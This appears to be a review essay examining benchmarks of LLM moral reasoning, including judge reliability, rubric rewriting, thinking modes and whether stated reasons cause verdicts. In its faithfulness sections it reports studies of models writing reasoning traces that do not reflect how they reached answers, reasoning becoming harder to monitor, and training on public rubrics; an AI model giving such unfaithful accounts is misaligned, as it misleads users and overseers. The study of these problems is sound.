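Hundreds of thousands of criteria are too many to mark by hand, so a judge model, GPT-oss-120b, marks whether each answer meets each criterion. To check this judge, Chiu and colleagues had three models answer 100 scenarios and asked two experts to mark the answers independently, making 7,176 decisions each. They report that the experts agreed well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.75 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

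They then compared candidate judges' marks with one expert's using macro-F1, a score from 0 to 100 that gives equal weight to getting the yeses and the noes right. They took each judge's lowest score across five groups of answers. GPT-5 did best with 77.5, and GPT-oss-120b came second with 76.3 at about an eightieth of the cost.

An F1 of 76 is no worse than human experts achieved, according to a table in the appendix. Over all the answers, the human expert's F1 was 74.9 and GPT-oss-120b's was 77.2, so the judge matched the reference marks slightly better than another philosopher did. The human score also raises doubts about the reference marks. For yes-or-no decisions, an F1 of 74.9 corresponds to a kappa of about 0.50, and a kappa of 0.75 would require an F1 of about 87.5. The two kappas can't both describe the same set of marks. If the lower kappa is right, philosophers often disagreed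 about whether an answer met a criterion, even though the criteria were meant to be objective.

Errors of this kind matter less for an average over thousands of criteria than for a single answer, but they can still distort the average. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of the criteria that an answer meets and 30% of those it doesn't. A model that meets 70% of the criteria would score 72%, and a successor that meets 80% would score 78%. The judge would rank the models correctly but understate the ten-point improvement as six points.

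The judge's instructions, as Zhu and Lazar reproduce them, include the answer and the criterion but not the dilemma. A judge working from these alone can't tell when an answer gets the facts of the case wrong, unless a criterion reveals it. Judges may also be less reliable on rubrics tied to a particular moral theory. *Does LLM Alignment Really Need Diversity?* describes a smaller judge, built to imitate GPT-5's marking, that agreed with GPT-5 87% of the time on the main rubrics but only 69% on the theory-based ones. Agreement with GPT-5 is a weaker test than agreement with philosophers.

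One of the benchmark's examples suggests that the judge can be lenient. In it, an AI tutor at a chess academy must decide whether to give students less help. To meet one criterion, the model must consider that stunted thinking will make students play worse in tournaments. The judge passed GPT-5 mini, which noted the coaches' worry about critical thinking and the approaching championship but never clearly said that the students would play worse.

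Chiu and colleagues also tested whether the rubrics favour one side of a dilemma. Six experts wrote essays of low, medium and high quality on 30 scenarios, and five others wrote high-quality essays for the opposite conclusions. The scores separated the three levels of quality. The high-quality essays averaged 0.53 on one side and 0.55 on the other, a difference that chance could easily explain. With only 30 scenarios, the test could have missed a small bias, but a large one is unlikely.

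These essays are the closest thing to a human score on the benchmark, although the scale used to score them is unclear. If they were scored like the models' answers, the philosophers' best essays met criteria worth only 53 to 55% of the total weight, while the models' answers averaged 72.3%. If the figures are on a scale from −1 to 1, they correspond to about 77%, roughly level with the best model. The comparison is loose because the essays were only about 500 words long and covered few scenarios. Still, the philosophers did not clearly beat the best model under either interpretation, so a score in the seventies is weak evidence of poor moral reasoning.

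### Thinking traces and final answers

The main results of Chiu and colleagues are about thinking traces. Their appendix also grades the final answers, which contain the justifications that users read. The averages over the 14 models are as follows:

| Dimension | Satisfied in thinking traces | Satisfied in final answers |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying | 52.7% | 68.9% |
| Clear process | 53.6% | 72.1% |
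| Logical process | 47.9% | 64.9% |
| Helpful outcome | 50.1% | 73.0% |
| Harmless outcome | 81.1% | 85.1% |

(The text of the paper gives lower averages for the traces, such as 41.5% for logical process, but the figures above match the individual models' scores in its table.)

Models score highest on avoiding harm and lowest on logical process in both columns. In a summary for Scale AI, a data company that took part in the project, Handoko, Siegel and Lee (2026, *MoReBench*) concluded from the traces that models "will not be harmful, but might be illogical". The final answers support a milder version of this, since they satisfied almost two-thirds of the logical criteria.

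The high score for harmlessness also needs some discounting. The benchmark has about as many negative criteria as harmlessness criteria, and both harmlessness criteria in the Himalayan rubric describe mistakes to avoid. If that is typical, a model earns most of its harmlessness points by leaving things out. It usually has to write something specific to earn points for logical process, so the gap between the two scores partly reflects how the rubrics work.

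The traces are also a poor basis for comparing developers, because closed models usually provide only summaries of theirs. Gemini 2.5 Pro's traces had the lowest score of all, 36.1, but its final answers had the fifth highest, 74.3. The summaries probably left out much of what the judge scored.

A smaller model scored highest on the traces in each of the five families with more than one size. Chiu and colleagues suggest that large models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. They report the same pattern for the final answers, but in their table the larger model scored higher in two families. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 65.5 and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 scored 63.4, while the larger of the two Qwen3 models scored 77.6 and the smaller 75.4. Overall, size seems to have made little difference.

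Scores on the traces also did not follow scores on tests of mathematics, coding, general knowledge or user preference. The correlations were between −0.25 and 0.22 for the traces, and between −0.12 and 0.43 for the final answers. Handoko and colleagues infer that moral reasoning is a distinct capability. That may be true, but with only 14 models a correlation has to exceed about 0.53 to be statistically significant, so the data can't rule out a moderate link. The models were also all fairly capable and from a single year, which makes any link harder to detect.

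A smaller companion benchmark of 150 scenarios specifies which moral theory the model should apply. The traces scored highest for Kantian ethics (65.9) and utilitarianism (64.8), and lowest for a form of contractarianism (56.7), which derives morality from bargains between self-interested people. Chiu and colleagues describe this as partiality towards the first two theories. But a model can apply a theory well without preferring it, and the training data may simply contain more text about those two. In a separate analysis, none of 16 value preferences, such as a preference for privacy or for truthfulness, was significantly related to models' scores on the main benchmark. That fits the aim of grading reasoning without favouring particular values, although the sample of 14 models is again small.

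### What models put in their own rubrics

Zhu and Lazar argue that the original test doesn't elicit all the moral considerations that models can name. Chiu and colleagues asked each model only for its reasoning and decision, whereas the philosophers' task was to list as many considerations as they could. A model that responds with one coherent argument will leave out considerations it could easily have named.

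Zhu and Lazar therefore gave models the philosophers' task. For 100 scenarios, the models wrote rubrics from a condensed version of the experts' instructions, and GPT-oss-120b decided whether each of the experts' points appeared somewhere in the model's list. Coverage was much higher than in the same models' ordinary answers:

| Model | Experts' content covered by the model's rubric | Score of the model's ordinary answers |
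|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0 | 70.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0 | 68.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6 | 71.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.2 | 53.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 85.7 | 54.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 83.1 | 58.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 81.2 | 54.4 |

The first three rows support the claim that leading models can name most of what philosophers consider relevant. The other four rows make the test look too easy. They are for small, older models whose ordinary answers scored roughly 10 to 18 points lower than the leading models' answers, yet Llama 3.1 8B covered more of the experts' content than Gemini 2.5 Pro. Zhu and Lazar conclude that even small models have enough moral knowledge. Alternatively, the judge may accept loose matches. It could count a rubric that says "considers the effects on everyone involved" as a match for a dozen of the experts' points.

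Two controls would help decide between these explanations. The first is to compare a rubric with a list written for a different dilemma, which would show how much of the rubric generic criteria can cover. The second is to have another philosopher independently write a rubric for the same dilemma. If that rubric covered only 70% of the first philosopher's points, a model's coverage of 89% would be either remarkable or a sign that the judge is lenient.

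Models also listed considerations that the experts had missed. In one scenario, a journalist is unsure whether to write an anniversary feature about a band whose singer faces credible allegations of misconduct. The experts and GPT-5.4 each raised points that seem worthwhile and that the other missed. The experts noted that the other band members may be blameless and that someone else may write the feature anyway. GPT-5.4's response included the points that the journalist, a lifelong fan, may be biased and could consult an editor.

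Zhu and Lazar counted such differences in 100 scenarios, comparing the experts' rubrics with those of 11 models. They found 5,748 points that only a model had made and 2,542 that only the experts had made, a ratio of 2.26. They chose scenarios in which the experts seemed to have the most points of their own, so the ratio may be higher elsewhere. But 2,559 of the models' extra points fell under "practical wisdom or framing", which includes good advice for almost any dilemma, such as connecting the reasoning to the conclusion and presenting the dilemma in a balanced way. The ratio falls to about 1.6 without that category. The two sides were nearly equal on consequences, harms and benefits, with 917 points made only by the experts and 878 made only by the models. Zhu and Lazar accept that some of the extra points may not count as moral considerations.

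### Rewriting the experts' criteria

If models know the relevant considerations, the scores of their ordinary answers need another explanation. Zhu and Lazar blame the wording of the rubrics. They found 5,181 pairs in which an expert's criterion and a model's criterion made the same or nearly the same point, then had the judge apply both to the same answer. Answers met the experts' version 81.4% of the time and the models' version 89.4% of the time. In one scenario, about a student who wants to keep a German shepherd at college, an answer failed the expert's criterion but met the model's. The expert's criterion required an honest assessment of whether a small dormitory room is suitable and humane for a large dog, while the model's required the answer to consider the dog's welfare and whether the place suits it.

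The reanalysis next applied the benchmark's own rule that a criterion should describe what most good answers would include. GPT-5.4 checked all 11,450 criteria for the 500 public scenarios and proposed new wording for those it classified as too narrow, and Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed the proposals. This process changed 5,043 criteria, or 44%. With the new wording, the mean score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3, and each model gained 16.8 to 20.8 points.

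The criticism of the experts' rubrics is probably partly right. The point about Alex being the strongest climber is an example of what Zhu and Lazar mean. Requiring at least 20 separate criteria may also have led experts to include marginal points, especially since the shortest scenarios have fewer than 50 words. On a sample of 100 scenarios, three models from different developers (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K2.5) all judged that the experts' criteria broke the rule more often than those of any of 14 models.

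The 44% figure is less secure because it depends on GPT-5.4, the strictest of the three judges. Only 23.8% of the experts' criteria were too narrow according to all three. GPT-5.4 also judged about 31% of the model-written criteria too narrow. No philosopher checked the judgments or the new wording.

The reanalysis also risks circularity, because a model may judge a consideration unnecessary when models rarely mention it. Strong models satisfied about 58% of the criteria that were later changed and about 87% of those left unchanged. This gap would appear if the changed criteria were unreasonably narrow, but also if GPT-5.4 had selected the considerations that models tend to miss.

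The rewritten criteria are also sometimes much easier. In a scenario about refusing medication, an expert's criterion required the answer to describe the bad precedent set by habitually ignoring a therapist's advice. The new version requires it to address the importance of the therapist's recommendation and the user's reasons for hesitating. Almost any relevant answer would do that, since those two things make up the dilemma. The new version also tests two things at once, which the original instructions forbid. After the rewrite, strong models satisfied 96.3% of the changed criteria and two small models satisfied 94.4%. Some of the 18-point gain therefore comes from correcting unfair wording and some from lowering the demands, and the study can't separate the two. Philosophers could separate them by rewriting a sample of the criteria without knowing which ones models had failed.

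The higher scores are also weak evidence of how well models weigh considerations. An answer could mention the firm's loss, the uncertain evidence and the friend's job, then recommend a report without explaining why the loss matters more than the other two. Criteria for logical process are supposed to detect this omission, but Zhu and Lazar don't report the rewritten scores by dimension, so it's unclear how much the benchmark's weakest result has changed. They claim that their results support the view that models can weigh considerations, but they are more cautious about whether the final recommendation fits the weighing, because testing that would require checking for logical errors and coherence, which rubrics don't do.

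Finally, the rewritten benchmark separates models poorly. Scores range from 84.2 to 91.8, and Gemma 3 4B, a very small model, gets 89.0, slightly above Gemini 3.1 Pro. A rubric that includes only points most good answers make can identify a bad answer but can't distinguish a good one from an excellent one. Scores bunched near the top of the scale were also a problem for the Kohlberg stages.

### Newer models on the same rubric

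The original rubrics are more useful for comparing model releases because scores on them are further below the maximum. Both papers used the same 500 scenarios and the same judge, and for each of the four models that appear in both, the two scores differ by at most 0.8 points, so it is reasonable to combine the papers' figures for final answers. In the table below, the scores for Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 come from Chiu and colleagues and the rest from Zhu and Lazar.

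| Earlier model | Score | Later model | Score | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 65.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.0 | +7.5 |
| GPT-5 | 73.2 | GPT-5.4 | 70.2 | −3.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.1 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.6 | −3.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 73.9 | DeepSeek V3.2 Exp | 69.1 | −4.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75.0 | Gemini 3 Flash | 68.6 | −6.4 |

Four of the five later models scored lower than their predecessors. Claude's gain looks even larger in Zhu and Lazar's table alone, from 63.4 for Sonnet 4 to 73.0 for Opus 4.6, but that compares Sonnet with Anthropic's larger and more expensive line. With the rewritten rubrics, the older Gemini Pro model still scores higher than the newer one, 91.8 to 88.9.

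These results don't show that most developers' models have become worse at moral reasoning. Zhu and Lazar don't report how long the answers were, and a model trained to be more concise will mention fewer considerations. Length may also explain Claude's gain. In the earlier paper, the two Claude models wrote only about 2,100 and 2,300 characters per answer and had the lowest scores, while every other model wrote at least 4,000. If Opus 4.6 writes more, some of its 7.5-point gain doesn't reflect better judgment. Differences in settings, such as how long a model may think, could also affect scores. Strong models already satisfy most of the broad criteria, so a change in their score mostly reflects how many narrow points they mention, which is the part of the benchmark that Zhu and Lazar dispute.

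The evidence of progress over a longer period is better, at least for small models. Qwen 2.5 7B, from 2024, scored 58.4 on Zhu and Lazar's sample of 100 scenarios, and Qwen 3.5 9B scored 72.4 on all 500. The sample seems slightly harder than the full set, since the three leading models scored two to three points lower on it. Even allowing for that, the newer model is more than ten points ahead. It is only modestly larger than the older one, and it also scored higher than GPT-5.4.

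These figures suggest that small models have caught up with large ones in how many relevant considerations they mention, while the large models' scores have stayed around the low seventies. It is unknown whether this has continued, because the leaderboard on the *MoReBench* website was still marked "coming soon" in March 2026 and there appear to be no published scores for models newer than those Zhu and Lazar tested. Future scores will also be harder to interpret, because 500 of the rubrics are public and researchers have already used them as a training reward. A model trained on them could learn to mention what the philosophers listed without getting better at unfamiliar dilemmas. Chiu and colleagues kept the other 500 scenarios private to guard against this.

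## Whether the stated reasons produce the verdict: models with and without a thinking step

A rubric can record which considerations a justification mentions, but not whether any of them influenced the verdict. To test for that influence, researchers change something and check whether the verdict and the stated reasons change together. Suppose a model tells the employee to talk to her friend first because her only evidence is a remark. If that reason produced the advice, the advice should change, or at least weaken, when the firm already has a receipt that proves the claim false, but not when the dinner moves to another restaurant. *Faithful Action-unit Causal Reasoning for Counterfactually Faithful Emotion Explanations* (2026), a paper on how models explain their readings of emotion, tests explanations with both kinds of change.

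### How to test for faithfulness

Some tests change the prompt. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues pushed models towards a particular answer, for instance by making option A correct in every worked example. The answers shifted, and the models gave plausible explanations for the new answers without mentioning what had caused the shift. In a moral version, the employee might mention that she hopes not to report her friend. If the advice then changed from "report it" to "wait" and the justification cited only uncertain evidence, that justification would be unfaithful.

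Other tests change the reasoning. *LIFT* (2025) replaces one step of a model's reasoning with a counterfactual statement and measures how much less likely the original answer becomes:

faithfulness of step i = log p(a | q, r) − log p(a | q, r⁽ⁱ⁾)

Here q is the question, a is the answer, r is the original reasoning and r⁽ⁱ⁾ is the same reasoning with step i replaced. Suppose a model gives "talk to her first" a probability of 0.8 after its own reasoning. If the probability falls to 0.4 when "the only evidence is her remark" becomes "the firm has the receipt", the step scores log 2, or about 0.69. If it stays at 0.8, the step scores 0. *RFEval* (2026) counts reasoning as faithful only if inserting different reasoning affects what the model goes on to write and the model's reasoning and answer take the same side.

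A score of 0 doesn't always mean that a reason played no part. If a model has two reasons for its advice and each is sufficient alone, removing either one leaves the verdict in place. A verdict settled early can also still depend on the justification written after it. *Reasoning or Rationalization?* (2026) found this in a fact-checking experiment with a model that fills in its answer over several passes instead of writing from left to right. The verdict was settled in the first few passes but still depended strongly on the quality of the justification that followed. When the researchers fixed a wrong verdict in advance, the model wrote a justification for the correct answer in 44% of cases.

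The main studies of moral reasoning use less precise methods. They switch the model's thinking step on or off, ask for the verdict before or after the reasons, or classify the text of the reasoning. None of them replaces a model's stated moral reason and then measures the effect on the verdict.

### Five models with thinking off and on

Madur's *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (May 2026) compares five models, each with thinking off and on. The 100 scenarios included 15 trolley problems, 25 cases based on moral foundations theory and 10 current controversies, such as autonomous weapons. The other 50 were 10 cases in two wordings each and 10 cases in three versions each, which varied the people involved.

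Every model answered each scenario three times in each setting, and 2,963 of the 3,000 attempts produced a usable response. Each time, the model filled in a form with a verdict, a confidence rating, an ethical framework chosen from six options, two or three sentences of reasoning and a principle. Madur took the majority answer in each setting and counted how often it differed between settings. The table gives 95% confidence intervals in brackets. Tokens are words or parts of words.

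| Model | Verdict changed | Named framework changed | Average thinking, in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1% (0–3) | 9% (4–15) | 33 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1% (0–3) | 10% (4–16) | 532 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6% (2–11) | 11% (5–18) | 84 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 8% (3–14) | 19% (12–27) | 912 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 9% (4–15) | 15% (8–22) | 2,639 |

In every model family, the moral framework that the models named changed more often than their verdict. Madur concludes that thinking relabels the reasons more often than it changes the verdict.

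Some of the relabelling is probably noise. Even within one setting, a model's three responses disagreed about the framework in 4 to 22 of the 100 scenarios, but about the verdict in at most 7. A model whose label varied in 22 scenarios could get a different majority label in up to about 15 by chance alone. Comparing two batches of responses from the same setting, as in the null test Kaplan recommends, would show how much of the difference is real. The framework can also change in more ways than the verdict, because there are six frameworks and only two verdicts. Each framework's overall share moved by no more than about five percentage points, and the shift wasn't statistically significant for any single model.

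The amount of thinking also differed greatly between models. Claude's 33 tokens are only a sentence or two, so its verdicts may have stayed steady because it hardly thought. Gemini's thinking couldn't be turned off completely, so its figures compare minimal thinking with a little more. The table therefore gives some information about each model, but it can't show which developer's models respond most to thinking.

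Turning thinking on made almost no difference to how much the five models agreed overall. On the 21 scenarios that Madur selected because the models had disagreed with thinking off, the average number of pairs of models that agreed rose from 5.4 to 6.7 out of 10. But agreement on scenarios selected this way would probably have risen somewhat on any second attempt. The increase also wouldn't be statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons in the study.

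### Relabelling, or two routes to one verdict

A model that changes its moral framework but not its verdict may have reached the verdict first and then used whatever theory was available to justify it. It may also have found two good arguments for the same verdict. For example, the employee should talk to her friend first because an accused person has a right to answer, and because a mistaken report would do more harm than a short delay.

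The labels are too coarse to decide between these explanations. On the standard trolley problem, all five models approved of diverting the trolley and called their reasoning utilitarian. But GPT-5.5 added that the worker who dies is not a means to saving the others in the way that victims in some other versions are. This consideration is deontological, meaning it concerns duties and rights instead of outcomes. GPT-5.5 could therefore give the same argument again and label it deontological.

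Cases where the theories disagree would be more informative. When the only way to save five workers was to push a stranger off a footbridge, Gemini approved and called its reasoning utilitarian, while the other four refused and called theirs deontological. If a model changed its label in a case like this but kept its verdict, readers could learn nothing from the label about how it had decided. Madur gives the framework changes only as a total for each model but has published all the responses, so someone else could check whether this happened.

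The form also asks for the verdict before the framework and the reasons. These models write from left to right, so if they fill in the form in order with thinking off, they write the reasons too late to influence the verdict, though both may still come from the same internal processing. With thinking on, they write their trace first, and it can affect everything after it.

Madur also checked whether the named framework matched the trace, by counting terms such as "duty" and "net benefit". The two matched at least 90% of the time for DeepSeek, Gemini and Qwen, 58% for GPT-5.5 and 24% for Claude. The last two figures are weak evidence of a mismatch, because OpenAI and Anthropic provided only summaries of the traces, and only 25 of Claude's 286 texts contained any of the terms. The high figures don't establish faithfulness either, because the named framework can match a trace that had no effect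 on the verdict.

One of the printed examples is a small test of faithfulness. With thinking off, DeepSeek-V3.1 excused an unemployed parent and a parent with a delayed pay cheque for stealing from a supermarket, citing the duty to care for one's children. It condemned a middle-class professional who simply didn't pay, citing property rights. Madur counts this as inconsistency between demographic groups, but the thieves also differ in need, which is morally relevant. The verdict and the reasons both changed with need, as they should if the reasons are faithful. However, the reply about the professional includes the claim that theft is wrong whatever the thief's social situation, which is inconsistent with excusing the two parents.

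With thinking on, the number of cases with mixed verdicts fell from 3 of 10 to 1 for DeepSeek and from 2 to 1 for both GPT-5.5 and Qwen. These are too few cases to show that thinking makes models fairer, especially if some of the variation was justified.

### Reasons before and after the verdict

In *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025) had models either reason step by step and then decide, or decide and then explain the decision. They wrote 640 versions of a dilemma in which a self-driving car's brakes fail and the model must choose which of two groups to save. The groups had one to five members and differed in age, gender, fitness or social status.

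The researchers' classification scheme, MoralLens, has 16 kinds of reason. Eight are consequentialist, such as saving the most lives, and eight are deontological, such as treating everyone equally. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, classified the reasons. Its F1 score was 0.82, where 1 is perfect, on a sample the researchers labelled by hand.

Consequentialist reasons outnumbered deontological ones by 23 percentage points when the reasons came after the verdict, but by only 5 points when they came first. Henselmans and colleagues found a similar difference between justifications and traces. The MoralLens paper states in its summary that reasoning before the verdict tends to favour deontology. The average across all models doesn't support this, since even the reasons given first leaned slightly towards consequences, except in the cases about gender and social status, where they leaned towards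 deontology.

The reasons differed in kind, but so did the verdicts. On a scale from 0 (always saving the smaller group) to 1 (always saving the larger), models scored 0.64 when they decided first and 0.79 when they reasoned first. Models cited consequences more often when they decided first, even though they saved fewer people, possibly because MoralLens also counts reasons such as a person's future contribution or physical strength as consequentialist. For example, a model gives a consequentialist reason if it saves one doctor instead of five criminals because of the good she will do.

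Samway and colleagues suggest that models that decide first rely on learned associations with particular kinds of people, then construct a justification based on consequences. This is plausible, but different verdicts need different reasons, so some of the gap between the two conditions would appear even if every justification were faithful. Comparing only the vignettes on which a model reached the same verdict in both conditions would remove this problem.

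Models that cited the number of lives more often tended to save the larger group more often, and such links between reasons and choices were generally stronger when the reasoning came first. Samway and colleagues take this as a sign that reasoning before the verdict is more faithful, but accept that they can't establish causation. The correlations are across different models, so they can't show that a given model would have chosen differently with different reasons. The change in verdicts between the two conditions is better evidence that writing the reasons first affects the decision, though it doesn't show which of the reasons has the effect.

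The reasons also varied with the facts of the case. Every model gave more consequentialist reasons when the groups differed in size and more deontological ones when they were equal. This is reasonable, because a choice between one person and another can't be made by comparing numbers.

Training a model to reason had a different effect from asking an ordinary model to reason before answering. Samway and colleagues compared six reasoning models with their closest ordinary counterparts, and told the ordinary models to think step by step. Five of the reasoning models gave more consequentialist reasons than their counterparts, and the sixth, DeepSeek R1, gave slightly fewer. All six saved the larger group more often than their counterparts did. More reasoning therefore doesn't lead models to favour one moral theory.

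### Reasons that change from step to step

*Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (Huang, Kwak and An, March 2026) examined how the ethical frameworks in models' reasoning change from step to step. GPT-5, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B each worked through 1,200 scenarios from three older collections, reasoning in four set steps. GPT-OSS-120B then divided 100 points among five ethical frameworks for each step. The framework with the most points changed between consecutive steps 55 to 58% of the time, and only 16 to 18% of responses kept the same leading framework throughout.

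The models' reasoning shifted less than these figures suggest. The leading framework typically received only about 35 of the 100 points, so a small difference in emphasis could put another framework in front. The prompt also asked for several perspectives at the third step, where all three models moved towards utilitarianism. Someone advising the employee might reasonably begin with the duty not to deceive, consider what kind of friend she wants to be, and then weigh the likely harm.

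Huang and colleagues also report a "faithfulness" score, which measures how well one step of a response follows from another. Whenever the framework changed between two steps, GPT-OSS-120B classified the change as logically justified or unjustified and gave a confidence rating. A justified change scored that rating divided by 100, and an unjustified one scored 0. Responses with no change automatically scored 1. The score isn't a causal measure, because an argument could get a perfect score without having influenced the verdict.

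The average scores are low, at 0.185 to 0.191, and nearly all of that comes from the responses that scored 1 automatically. The remaining responses must have averaged only about 0.01 to 0.03, which means the judge rejected almost every change of framework. Human annotators, however, found the changes justified in 94.4% of 90 judgments. The paper suggests that most changes lack an explicit justification, but its annotators' judgments make it more likely that the judge was far too strict.

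A second experiment is closer to a causal test. Six OpenAI models answered 100 scenarios, either choosing their own frameworks or following one that the researchers had assigned. With four-step reasoning, the models' verdicts matched the benchmark's labels 60.8% of the time when they chose their own frameworks and 53.4% when they followed an assigned one. The framework used in the reasoning therefore seems to have affected some verdicts. But a model that has to reason as a strict Kantian may report what a Kantian would conclude, so we can infer little from this result about the reasons a model gives when it chooses its own framework.

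Huang and colleagues also trained simple classifiers (probes) to predict the mix of frameworks from the internal activity of the two open models. The probes did better than a baseline that used only the average mix at each step. But the activity was recorded just after the model finished writing the step, so the probes may have detected what the model had just written rather than what produced its decision.

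### Higher marks for reasoning models

In *Auditing the Ethical Logic of Generative AI Models*, Neuman, Coleman and colleagues (2025) asked whether reasoning models give better justifications, regardless of what produces their verdicts. They scored responses from 0 to 100 on analytic quality, breadth of ethical considerations, depth of explanation, consistency (giving the same reasoning and decisions when asked again) and decisiveness. Human judges helped develop these dimensions, but language models did the grading.

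In the main comparison, GPT-4o graded seven models on six new dilemmas, including itself. It put itself first with 88.8 and DeepSeek R1, the only reasoning model in the group, last with 73.0. The evidence in favour of reasoning models comes from separate comparisons within model families, for which the tables don't name the grader:

| Model | Task | Words | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Moral dilemmas | 529 | 65.5 |
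| o1 | Moral dilemmas | 1,512 | 89.0 |
| o1 with Deep Research | Moral dilemmas | 9,765 | 98.0 |
| DeepSeek V3 | First set of prompts | 1,139 | 94.8 |
| DeepSeek R1 | First set of prompts | 1,163 | 93.2 |

The OpenAI reasoning models scored higher on all five dimensions, but they also wrote far more. The DeepSeek models wrote about the same amount, and the reasoning version scored no higher. Neuman and colleagues also report large gains for the newer Claude and Gemini models, whose answers were five to ten times longer. They warn that a grader may reward elaborate explanation, and that a low score may reflect brevity rather than poor reasoning. The marks also depend heavily on the task and the comparison, as R1's two scores of 73.0 and 93.2 show.

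The audit therefore doesn't show that a thinking step improves the argument. OpenAI's models differed in other ways besides whether they reasoned first, and nobody compared answers of equal length. A better test would use Madur's method of changing only the thinking setting and have people grade shortened answers. Higher marks still wouldn't show that the stated reasons produced the verdict, because the grader saw only the finished text.

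### Whether the cause of the verdict matters

Research on other subjects gives little reason to assume that reasoning models are faithful. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025) extended Turpin's result to models with thinking traces. According to Kasat and colleagues' summary, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 routinely wrote traces that didn't reflect how they had reached their answers. *RFEval* found that reinforcement learning, the usual way to train reasoning models, can reduce faithfulness while accuracy stays the same. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra had become harder to monitor.

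One reply is that someone who wants good advice need not care whether the stated reasons produced the verdict. A justification is an argument, and a reader can judge whether its premises are true and support its conclusion without knowing what caused the conclusion. A barrister's case for a client may be sound even though she made it because she was paid. If the employee's only evidence is a remark, that is a reason to talk to her friend first, whether or not it contributed to the model's verdict.

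The reply is correct about soundness, but it is strongest when readers can check the argument themselves. Someone who has already decided on a conclusion tends to leave out what counts against it, and a model that writes reasons to fit a verdict may do the same. A philosopher with a rubric might notice the omission, but the employee may not, particularly if she asked for advice because she didn't know what to consider. The barrister's audience at least knows that the barrister is arguing for one side and that it will hear from the other.

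Faithfulness matters more for predicting what a model will do next. It also matters for moral competence, which depends on what the verdicts are based on. In the plain reply from the first section, the model told the employee to wait unless she approves her friend's claims. If that condition reflects how the model decides, she can expect different advice for a colleague who does approve them, but otherwise the colleague might also be told to wait.

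## Whether the reasons hold when the same dilemma is told differently

The employee with the expense problem might describe it angrily one day and apologetically the next, or ask on behalf of "a colleague". If the facts are the same, a consistent model should give her the same verdict for the same reasons. Researchers can test this without deciding which verdict is right or what produced it, so consistency is easier to measure than soundness or faithfulness. But most researchers have counted changes of verdict and examined the reasons much less closely.

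### Disputes from Reddit, retold

In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), van Nuenen and Sachdeva used 2,939 posts from "Am I the Asshole?", a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask who was in the wrong. Four models chose one of five verdicts on each post (the narrator is at fault, the other party is, everyone is, nobody is, or more information is needed) and explained the choice in a paragraph. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was not one of the four, rewrote each post in 11 ways:

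| Kind of rewriting | What changed | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Surface | One trivial detail or sentence | A remark that the weather was unusually warm |
| Point of view | The narration, and any mention of Reddit | "My ex" becomes "their partner" |
| Persuasive cue | One sentence about who is to blame | "Most people I talked to say I overreacted" |

The researchers also changed how they asked for a judgment. They had the model explain its reasoning before giving a verdict, moved the instructions into the system message (where developers put standing instructions), or sent only the post and let the model reply freely. They counted a verdict as flipped if it differed from the one the model usually gave under the original conditions.

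| | GPT-4.1 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | DeepSeek V3 | Qwen2.5-72B | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surface | 7.3% | 7.1% | 8.2% | 7.6% | 7.5% |
| Point of view | 17.2% | 22.8% | 27.0% | 30.2% | 24.3% |
| Persuasive cue | 12.1% | 10.7% | 10.6% | 10.0% | 10.8% |
| Explanation first | 21% | 13% | 27% | 30% | 22.8% |
| System message | 39% | 11% | 19% | 21% | 22.5% |
| Free advice | 47% | 53% | 51% | 69% | 55% |
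| *Nothing changed, three attempts* | 3.9% | 6.2% | 13.4% | 9.8% | 8.3% |

All four models date from 2024 or early 2025, and the study didn't include their successors.

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva treat the verdict flips after surface edits as noise, because the models' verdicts varied about as often when the post was unchanged. But the last row counts an unchanged post if any of three attempts differed, while each rewritten post got only one attempt. A single new attempt at an unchanged post would differ from the usual verdict less often than the last row suggests. Trivial edits therefore probably flipped some verdicts, most clearly for GPT-4.1.

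The point-of-view result is harder to interpret. The original posts were already in the first person, so the "first-person" rewriting mainly removed the forum's vocabulary and changed the closing question to "Am I at fault?". It still flipped 21.3% of verdicts, compared with 27.3% for the third-person version. The models' instructions for these rewrites also used new labels and no longer mentioned the forum. Much of the effect may come from these changes rather than from who tells the story. A model given the forum's name may, for example, imitate the people who vote there.

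Some verdict flips caused by persuasive cues may be reasonable. For example, a narrator who adds that she has reacted this way before gives the model new evidence against her. Adding that other people blamed the narrator had the largest effect, raising the share of verdicts against the narrator by 4.3 percentage points.

### One conflict with two endings

In one post, a man had often seen his girlfriend become very anxious after drinking caffeine. When she asked him to make her an Earl Grey, he asked if she was sure and tried to nudge her towards changing her mind. She felt judged, and said she would no longer be able to talk to him if she became anxious later. The two versions differ in how he closes:

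| Ending | Verdicts |
|---|---|
| "Am I the asshole for questioning her decision??" | Three models blamed nobody and one blamed the girlfriend |
| "I don't think I did anything wrong here." | Three of the four models switched from blaming nobody to blaming him |

The reasons changed too. In response to the second version, Claude called him "paternalistic" and DeepSeek wrote that he should have respected her autonomy. Both points apply equally to the first version, since he did the same thing in it. A consistent adviser could give this reply to either:

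> It was reasonable to ask her once whether she was sure, because you've often seen what caffeine does to her. But the decision is hers, and trying to change her mind made her feel judged. It would be better to make her the tea and tell her she can still come to you if she gets anxious.

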